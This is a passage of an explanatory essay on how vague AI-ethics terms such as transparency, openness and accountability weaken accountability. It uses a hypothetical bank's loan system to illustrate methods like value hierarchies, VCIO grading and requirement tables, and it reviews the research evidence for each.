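*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes 24 cards, each with a short definition of a value and questions about how a product might affect it. Twelve professional designers used the cards in sessions of about 90 minutes to invent an AI product for students or city residents.

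One designer had planned a system that would suggest a break when it detected that a student was stressed. Placing the "autonomy" card beside the "creativity support" card led the designer to ask whether the system or the student should decide, and then to restructure the whole idea. Another designer had given every resident a personalised neighbourhood feed. After comparing values on a chart, this designer wondered whether people who all see different neighbourhoods are really living together, and added a feed that is the same for everyone.

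Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues conclude that ambiguity about values is useful early in a project because it makes designers state their assumptions and consider more options. Designers did find new options in the sessions, but no comparison group worked without the cards or with fixed requirements, so we can't tell whether ambiguity was the cause.

The cards also define each value, so these designers began with clearer terms than the bank's developers have. They still had to work out how a value applied to their product and what to do when two values conflicted. Eleven of the 12 came up with specific features only after using the cards. One, who had wanted a "trustworthy" system, used a card to arrive at data policies, audit trails and user controls. The study is therefore better evidence for starting with open questions than for leaving them unanswered.

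One result needs particular caution. Designers who saw cards about harm in the first ten minutes reportedly made 3.26 major revisions on average, against 1.84 for those who saw them later. More reflective designers may simply have looked at those cards sooner. The averages also look wrong, because no group of 12 or fewer people can average 3.26 whole revisions each. (Thirteen revisions among four people gives 3.25, and 23 among seven gives 3.29.)

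### Who fills in the meaning?

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, accepts that vague concepts can help people adapt ethical requirements to the situation, but warns that at worst they hide disagreements of principle, which emerge only when someone tries to apply the words. Mittelstadt's examples are "fairness" and "dignity", but "transparency" can hide disagreement in the same way. Everyone at the bank might support transparency while half of them assume the formula will stay secret.

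Developers then have to settle the question as they see fit. Mittelstadt points out that wide agreement on a principle doesn't justify the requirements people derive from it. The bank's staff can't defend publishing the formula, or refusing to, just by saying everyone favours transparency.

Doctors also work with broad principles, but they have ethics committees, licensing boards and professional bodies that examine difficult cases and can punish negligence. Mittelstadt thinks AI development lacks comparable institutions. He argues from the history of medicine and doesn't measure whether vaguer principles lead to worse AI systems.

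Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2018 that even real disclosure may not produce accountability. People can look inside a system without understanding it, or understand it but have no power to change it. An organisation can also hide important facts by releasing too much information. This argument is about disclosure rather than vocabulary, so it would apply even to a bank that defines its terms well. But a bank that treats "transparent" and "accountable" as the same thing is more likely to miss the problem. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, cites similar warnings that companies can substitute an ethics statement for real accountability.

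The term "openness" raises the question of who decides what it means. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, report on a workshop about "responsible openness", for which 75 people registered, 41 from academia and 11 from industry. Participants agreed on broad aims, such as sharing power more widely, but their specific proposals conflicted. One group wrote that openness "is compulsory" but also that systems should be closed when necessary to protect marginalised communities. One proposal would give developers of open models legal protection, while another would make developers liable for foreseeable harm.

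Smith, Patel and colleagues think disagreement about openness can be productive, but they argue that companies benefit from it. People have respectable reasons for full openness, partial openness and secrecy, so a company can defend almost any choice. This flexibility reinforces the company's power to define "responsible" openness.

That conclusion is an inference, since the workshop didn't follow any company's use of the word. The organisers also chose not to push for consensus, so the event can't show whether participants could have agreed on a definition. The dispute over open-washing partly supports the argument, because volunteers could test Meta's use of "open source" only after the Open Source Initiative published a definition for AI.

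### What a forum can do with a loose promise

A loose promise can weaken each part of accountability as Bovens defines it: the actor's report, the forum's judgement and the possible consequences. Suppose the bank has promised a financial ombudsman "transparent lending":

| Part of accountability | "Transparent" means a correct reason in every refusal letter | "Transparent" has no fixed meaning |
|---|---|---|
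| What the bank must report | The letters, and evidence that the reasons are correct | Whatever the bank thinks is relevant |
| What standard the ombudsman uses | Whether every letter has a correct reason | The bank's idea of transparency or the ombudsman's own |
| When consequences can follow | When a letter has no reason or a wrong one | When the ombudsman can show that the bank broke its promise, which the bank can dispute |

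*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) identifies an information gap between the actor and the forum as one of the main difficulties in holding AI to account. A loose promise widens that gap because the ombudsman doesn't know which facts the promise covers. The bank could answer every question truthfully without mentioning a test the ombudsman didn't know to ask about.

The bank could also change what it means by "transparent" after a failure. Suppose the developers first say that the word means giving correct reasons. When an auditor finds that one letter in ten gives the wrong reason, the developers reply that the system is transparent because the bank has published a description of its data. When that description turns out to be out of date, they say that transparency means telling applicants that the bank uses AI, which its website does.

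AI guidelines and laws use "transparency" in all three ways, so none of these replies is absurd. The developers don't have to lie to give them, and may even believe they are only clarifying what they meant.

A little arithmetic shows how much this helps them. Suppose each of the three tasks has a 20% chance of going wrong, independently of the others:

- If the bank commits to one task in advance, it has a 20% chance of failing.
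- If it commits to all three, it has a 49% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.8³).
- If it can pick the meaning afterwards, it fails only when all three go wrong, which has a 0.8% chance (0.2³).

In practice, a careless team would probably get several things wrong at once, so the last figure would be higher, though it could not exceed 20%. Either way, the bank's claim of success would be very weak evidence about its lending.

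*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) describes a related practice it calls "glosslighting". People use a term that invites a generous interpretation but keep a narrower technical meaning to fall back on. A supplier could sell "transparent AI" to a hospital and, after a complaint, say the term only meant that the system keeps logs.

That paper is a philosophical analysis of language, and none of the studies of development teams reports a team switching meanings after a failure. The risk follows from how the promise works, but nobody knows how often it happens. A fixed meaning also wouldn't remove other obstacles to accountability. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how accountability gets lost among the many organisations that contribute to an AI system, and how commercial secrecy makes this worse.

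### Fixing the meaning for one project

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) describes researchers who think it futile or even harmful to define terms such as explainability, but it favours defining them "once and for all". A single project can avoid this choice. The bank could write down what "transparent" means for its loan system and change the definition next year, as long as it records the old meaning, the new one, the date and the reason. The old meaning would still apply to earlier conduct, so the wrong letters in June would remain a failure even if the bank decided in July that letters were a bad way to inform people.

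This would preserve most of the flexibility that Gallie and Star and Griesemer value. People could keep arguing about the definition, and would more easily see that they disagreed. Departments could still interpret the word for their own work, and the written record would serve a similar purpose to Grinnell's notebooks.

Teams could also still learn from experience. The developers at the Scandinavian healthcare company changed their minds about the purpose of explanations after watching clinicians at work. A dated record would have allowed that change and helped outsiders tell it apart from an excuse.

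A written definition would weaken strategic ambiguity more. A vague goal attracts wide support partly because its supporters don't find out how much they disagree, and defining it makes them argue sooner. The bank's managers might lose the lawyers' support, or spend a month on definitions when they need the developers to start on Monday. They could reasonably put off the definition until they know more about what applicants want, but meanwhile the developers would be building the system on their own guesses.

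Medicine offers a precedent for revising standards openly. Mittelstadt describes how the American Medical Association's first code of ethics, from 1847, took a paternalistic view of doctors' duties, and how the profession later gave more weight to patients' autonomy. Atrocities in Nazi medical experiments led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. New wording followed a failure there, as it did at the imaginary bank. But the Nuremberg Code responded to wrongdoing that everyone could see, whereas the bank's developers changed their wording to deny that anything had gone wrong.

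Who can ask for a revision also matters. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone can't settle what vague values require, and that developers need ways to hear from the people a system affects. They treat dissent as a sign that a specification may need to change. If only the bank's developers can reopen the definition, they may record every change but make only the changes that suit them. An applicant who finds the letters useless also needs a way to get the definition reconsidered.

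### Can precise wording be worse?

A precise rule can protect the bank more than a vague one. Suppose the bank adopts the rule "every refusal letter must contain a reason". The developers could comply by writing "your score was too low" in every letter. An ombudsman applying the rule as written would have to accept this, but if the rule instead used the vaguer word "transparent", the ombudsman could object that applicants had learned almost nothing.

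The toolkit in the designers' study originally asked people to rate a design from 1 to 7 on each value. Of the 30 designers who reviewed that version, 21 questioned the scores. One asked, "What's the difference between a 5 and a 6 on Trust?" and expected to skip the rating. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues removed the scores.

The designers had only watched videos of the toolkit, so they were predicting how the ratings would work. A score of 5 for trust also looks more precise than it is, since nobody can check whether it should have been a 6. The Scandinavian company is better evidence of box-ticking, because its managers wanted to be finished with a detailed security standard.

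But the flaws in a precise rule are easier to see. Anyone who reads the bank's rule and one of its letters can tell that the bank followed the rule and that the rule requires too little. If the bank has promised only to be "transparent", a critic and the bank can argue indefinitely about whether it broke its promise.

Vague words can also support strong accountability if someone independent decides what they mean. The GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" is imprecise, but the EU's highest court used it to rule that a credit agency must do more than hand over its algorithm. If legislators had written an exact list of items instead, the agency might have supplied them all and still left the customer confused.

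*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the American legal system has ways to keep interpretations of unclear rules consistent. It finds that developers who train AI models on written principles have mostly neglected these methods, and that their principles are often too vague to comply with in a meaningful way.

The bank's promise has the same weakness if the bank chooses the word, interprets it and decides whether it has kept its promise. An ombudsman with the power to interpret "transparent lending" could make it a demanding standard, but the developers might not learn what it required until the first ruling.

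## How can a team turn the terms into separate requirements?

A bank's staff can turn a word such as "transparent" or "open" into requirements without waiting for an ombudsman to rule on what it means. Requirements are statements specific enough for someone to check whether the bank did what it promised. There are several methods for writing them. The staff still choose what the word means, but the methods make it easier for other people to see what they chose.

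Suppose a manager asks the developers of the bank's loan system to make it "open".

### From a value to a requirement

The ethicist of technology Ibo van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy in 2013. As Van de Poel explains in *Design for values* (2024), this method has three levels. Values are general statements of what is worth having, norms are what a value requires in a particular setting, and design requirements specify what developers should build.

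A team first has to decide what it means by a value, because different meanings lead to different requirements. Van de Poel's example is privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app needs a screen where users choose who sees what, and a database that stores their choices. If it means sharing data only where people find that appropriate, such as with a doctor but not an employer, the designers have to learn those expectations and build them into the app.

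The manager's "open" could mean that outsiders may copy the formula, that the public knows how the bank lends, or that applicants learn why the bank refused them. The developers can find out by working upwards, because van de Poel also lets a team start with a requirement and ask what it is for. If a developer suggests publishing the formula and the manager replies that refused applicants keep phoning to ask why, the manager wanted explainability. The hierarchy might then look like this:

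- **Value:** explainability
- **Norm:** refused applicants should be able to find out which facts led to the refusal and what would have changed it
- **Requirement:** every refusal letter gives the income and debt the bank used, the score, the pass mark and two changes that would have led to a loan

Each step involved a choice. The norm leaves out successful applicants, who may want to know how close they came to a refusal. A phone line might have met the norm as well as a letter, and explainability doesn't require two changes rather than three. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide with a similar example about users' autonomy, describes the layers as translations rather than deductions. The developers can't prove that their letter is what explainability requires, so they need to record which options they rejected, who decided and why.

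A record also makes it more acceptable for a small group to do the work. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, an account of a workshop on the method, says that inviting every interest group takes a lot of work, but that a smaller group can account for its decisions if it records them properly. One participant suggested keeping the record online and updating it over time. An ombudsman could use the bank's record to question the reason for a choice, as well as whether the letters went out.

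### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

A German method, set out in the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), adds a way to grade the result. It divides the task into four levels, called values, criteria, indicators and observables. Criteria define when a system fulfils a value. Indicators are questions used to check whether it meets a criterion, and observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst. The group wanted to put the grades on a label like the energy-efficiency label on a fridge, so that buyers could compare AI systems.

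The group also insists that nobody can deduce one level from another. In its example, everyone may agree that a lake's water quality matters, but people who drink from the lake and people who fish in it will use different criteria. Both can measure phosphate, but a low concentration is better for the drinkers than for the fish, so an exact measurement doesn't settle what the target should be.

The method doesn't prevent conflation either. The group's report defines transparency as explainability and interpretability, keeps accountability separate, and has no heading for openness. One of its transparency questions is whether people have used and tested the model before, and the best answer is that it is widely used, so a popular model would do well on that question even if nobody understood how it worked.

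*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) turned the method into a specification with answers graded from A to G, and it separates the terms more carefully. Its four criteria for transparency are documentation of the data, documentation of the system, intelligibility and access. Intelligibility has one question about users and another about the people a system affects, so the bank could get an A for its clerks and a G for its applicants. Under accountability, one question is whether people can contact someone with the power to enforce a review.

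The specification still gives little credit for openness. The best answer it lists for access to the system covers operators, authorities and intermediaries such as researchers and courts, possibly under a confidentiality agreement, which must not stop them from publishing their conclusions. The bank would get no extra credit for letting the public download its formula. The specification also combines its answers into one result for each value. Unless the bank published the separate answers, it would be hard to tell a bank with good records and poor explanations from one with poor records and good explanations.

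A team also can't copy another team's table unchanged. In *Implementing AI ethics*, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) adapted the method for a robot that looks for radioactive hazards and for a system that swaps faces for entertainment, and they argue that the indicators have to change with the context. Even the number of top-level values has changed between versions, from six in 2020 to five in 2022 and three in their 2025 version, one of which is "understanding".

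### Who needs which explanation?

*Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems* (Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues, 2022) analysed the AI ethics guidelines of 16 organisations, most of them Finnish. Fourteen included transparency, and 13 of those treated explainability as part of it. Although most of the guidelines combined the two terms, a team could still draw separate requirements from them because they contained many details about what to explain and to whom.

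Balasubramaniam and colleagues sorted these details under four questions: who gets the explanation, what it covers, in what situation they need it, and who or what provides it. They put the answers into a template like the "user stories" software teams already write. For the loan system, one requirement might be: "As a refused applicant, I want to get an explanation of the main reasons for my score from the bank's letter, when I learn of the refusal."

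The team would need to write a separate requirement for a developer who wants to find a bug. The Scandinavian healthcare company made this distinction only after building its explanations.

The template doesn't include a test or the name of anyone responsible. The answer to "who provides it" could be a piece of software, and only two of the 16 organisations addressed that question. The bank would have to add a test and the name of someone responsible, and write its requirements for openness, transparency and accountability in another form.

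### Four requirements instead of "open"

The developers could answer their manager with this table:

| Term | Requirement | Audience | Owner | Test | Known conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Publish the formula and pass mark under a licence that lets anyone use and change them | Researchers and consumer groups | Head of engineering | An outsider downloads the files and gets the same scores as the bank for 100 made-up applicants | People could work out which false figures would get them a loan |
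| Transparency | Publish a page on what data the system uses, how often it is wrong for different groups, and who set the pass mark | People thinking of applying | Product manager | At least 8 of 10 readers can correctly answer questions about the page | Error rates for a very small group could reveal facts about one applicant |
| Explainability | Put the income, debt, score, pass mark and two changes that would have led to a loan in every refusal letter | Refused applicants | Head of lending | Staff enter the changes from 50 letters a month into the system, and all reach the pass mark | A letter about a joint loan could reveal one partner's debts to the other |
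| Accountability | Have someone outside the lending team review disputed refusals within 14 days, and follow the ombudsman's ruling if the applicant complains further | Refused applicants and the ombudsman | Head of complaints | A tester disputes a refusal based on a planted error, and the reviewer corrects it in time | Reviews need old records that the bank might otherwise delete to protect privacy |

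The manager can accept some rows and reject others. If the aim was to help people who phone about refusals, the bank may need only the explainability and accountability rows. It would record that it considered publishing the formula but decided against it. It also couldn't honestly advertise the system as open. For a larger AI model, the team could borrow items for the first two rows from schemes such as the Model Openness Framework and the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

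Listing the tests beside the requirements also makes gaps in the tests easier to see. Entering the changes into the system shows that the letters are correct, but not that applicants understand them, so the bank would also need to ask some applicants.

Van de Poel describes four ways to handle a conflict between values, and the bank could try all of them on the risk of gaming. For example, it could estimate the benefits of openness and the losses from fraud on one scale, such as money, and choose the option with the best total. It could set a minimum for each value, such as publishing the formula as long as fraud stays below a fixed amount. It could also reinterpret openness and show the formula only to approved researchers. Under the definitions used here, that would be transparency towards the researchers, so the bank would have to move it to another row.

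The fourth way is to find a design that avoids the conflict. If the bank gets income and debt figures directly from employers and credit records, applicants gain much less by lying. They could still pay off a debt to reach the pass mark, but that isn't gaming, because the bank wants borrowers to have less debt. Keeping the formula secret would do little to prevent lying anyway, because the refusal letters already reveal it.

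### The same rule, read by different models

Even a written requirement may mean different things to different readers. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* measured this in language models. The researchers rephrased 56 principles that Anthropic, an AI company, had written for its Claude models as rules about a chatbot's response. Five open-weight models then judged whether responses in real conversations complied with the rules.

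For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For two of those rules, the share was over 85%. One of the two required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

The researchers first tried adding guidance on how to interpret a rule. They wrote 12 strategies based on how American courts read laws, such as keeping closely to the words or following the law's purpose, and told all five models to use the same strategy. They tested this on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. The models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no guidance. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the one about humanity's benefit.

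They then tried rewriting rules, with a different setup. A single model judged each conversation 12 times, once with each strategy, and the researchers looked for wordings that made the 12 judgements agree. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the judgements are the same and 1 when they split evenly between yes and no. These are the results for the five rules they rewrote, with the wording shortened:

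| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Don't infringe these rights | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce these risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |
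| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates these freedoms | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |

The decreases range from 72% to 95%. If one judgement in 12 differs from the rest, the entropy is about 0.41. An average of 0.413 therefore corresponds to one differing judgement in every conversation, and an average of 0.033 to one differing judgement in about 8% of conversations.

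Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most found no substantial change of meaning in the versions shown here. But three of the five rewrites turn a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. A recipe for soup doesn't oppose torture, and it doesn't condone torture either, so it arguably breaks the old rule and clearly satisfies the new one. Some of the extra agreement may have come from asking for less. (The paper's own discussion of this example swaps the two wordings.)

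The bank could make the same mistake. If it changed "letters must help applicants understand the refusal" to "letters must not mislead applicants", its staff would probably agree more often about which letters comply, but they would also agree that a letter containing only the word "declined" is acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that a more consistent reading may not be what the rule's writer intended.

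The results may not carry over to human teams. The models judged finished responses, whereas developers also have to decide what to build. The models couldn't ask each other what a rule meant, as colleagues can, and had no deadline to meet or manager to please. The rewriting test gave one model 12 instructions, and these may differ from one another less, or in other ways, than a lawyer and an engineer do. The rules were also broad moral demands with no specified audience, owner or test.

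The procedure is still easy to copy. The bank could give the same draft requirement and 20 sample letters to a lawyer, a developer and a complaints clerk, and ask each to decide alone which letters comply. If their answers differ, they can discuss whether the wording is unclear or they want different things, because rewriting the requirement fixes only unclear wording.

### Costs and objections

Separate requirements take more work to write, test and update. Hauschke and Hildebrandt's specification has 12 questions on transparency and 11 on accountability, plus others on privacy, fairness and reliability. It is meant for products that call for an especially high level of trust, and would be excessive for a formula with two weights. A table with four rows takes less work, but each row still needs an owner with time to run the test.

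The numbers can also look more reliable than they are. Suppose only 60% of readers would understand the bank's transparency page. If the bank tests the page on 10 people, there is about a 17% chance that at least eight will understand it and the page will pass. A larger test would reduce that risk, but nobody can calculate whether 80% is the right target. Van de Poel adds that there are no good methods yet for checking whether a design embodies the values its makers intended.

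A more serious objection is that the team may write definitions that suit itself. Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) warn in *Ethics as a service* that developers can pick whichever tool fits their most convenient understanding of a principle, and that outsiders find it harder to criticise a system objectively when its developers set the standard. They also worry that teams will treat such tools as a one-off test and become complacent. Negotiating with other groups may not solve this because, as van de Poel points out, a compromise can reflect the views of the most powerful people involved.

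The bank can reduce this risk by having someone independent approve the requirements and choose which letters to test. Morley and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at Digital Catapult, a British organisation that supports start-ups, where members of an independent ethics board discuss a company's answers with it. Several of the researchers worked there or sat on the board, so they had a stake in the approach, but they are frank about its limits.

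Some requirements are also hard to write in advance. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice*, a long-term study with clinicians, found that a simple graph of predictions worked well because it supported the way the clinicians already made decisions. It concludes that the best way to discover such requirements is to build prototypes and watch people use them. The bank should therefore treat its first table as a draft.

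### Is there evidence that it works?

No study appears to show that separating these terms helped a team build a better system or become more accountable. Van de Poel knows of few good examples of designs that addressed several values from start to finish and were systematically evaluated. *Candidate solutions for defining explainability requirements of AI systems* (2024), a literature review, found that researchers had not evaluated most proposed solutions in real projects. Morley and colleagues likewise found little evidence that tools for translating principles into practice make AI systems easier to govern.

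The existing trials are small and mainly examine whether people can use a method. Balasubramaniam and colleagues tried their template in interviews and a workshop for a 2023 paper, also called *Transparency and explainability of AI systems*, whose acknowledgements mention participants from only one company, Solita. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* gives early findings from eight practitioners at the lorry maker Daimler Truck. Martin and colleagues worked out indicators for their robot and face-swapping system. This shows that the method can fit two very different products, but not that either product improved.

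*Beyond the black box* (Solaimani and Long, 2025) gives some support to keeping the terms together. Its framework for financial institutions treats transparency, interpretability and accountability as three dimensions of explicability. The experts interviewed for the study thought that firms should address explicability as a whole and put it into practice step by step. A bank could do this with separate requirements if one person coordinated the four owners. The interviews record what experts recommend rather than how well it worked. None of these studies seems to have followed a complaint about a broken written requirement through to a consequence for the organisation that broke it.
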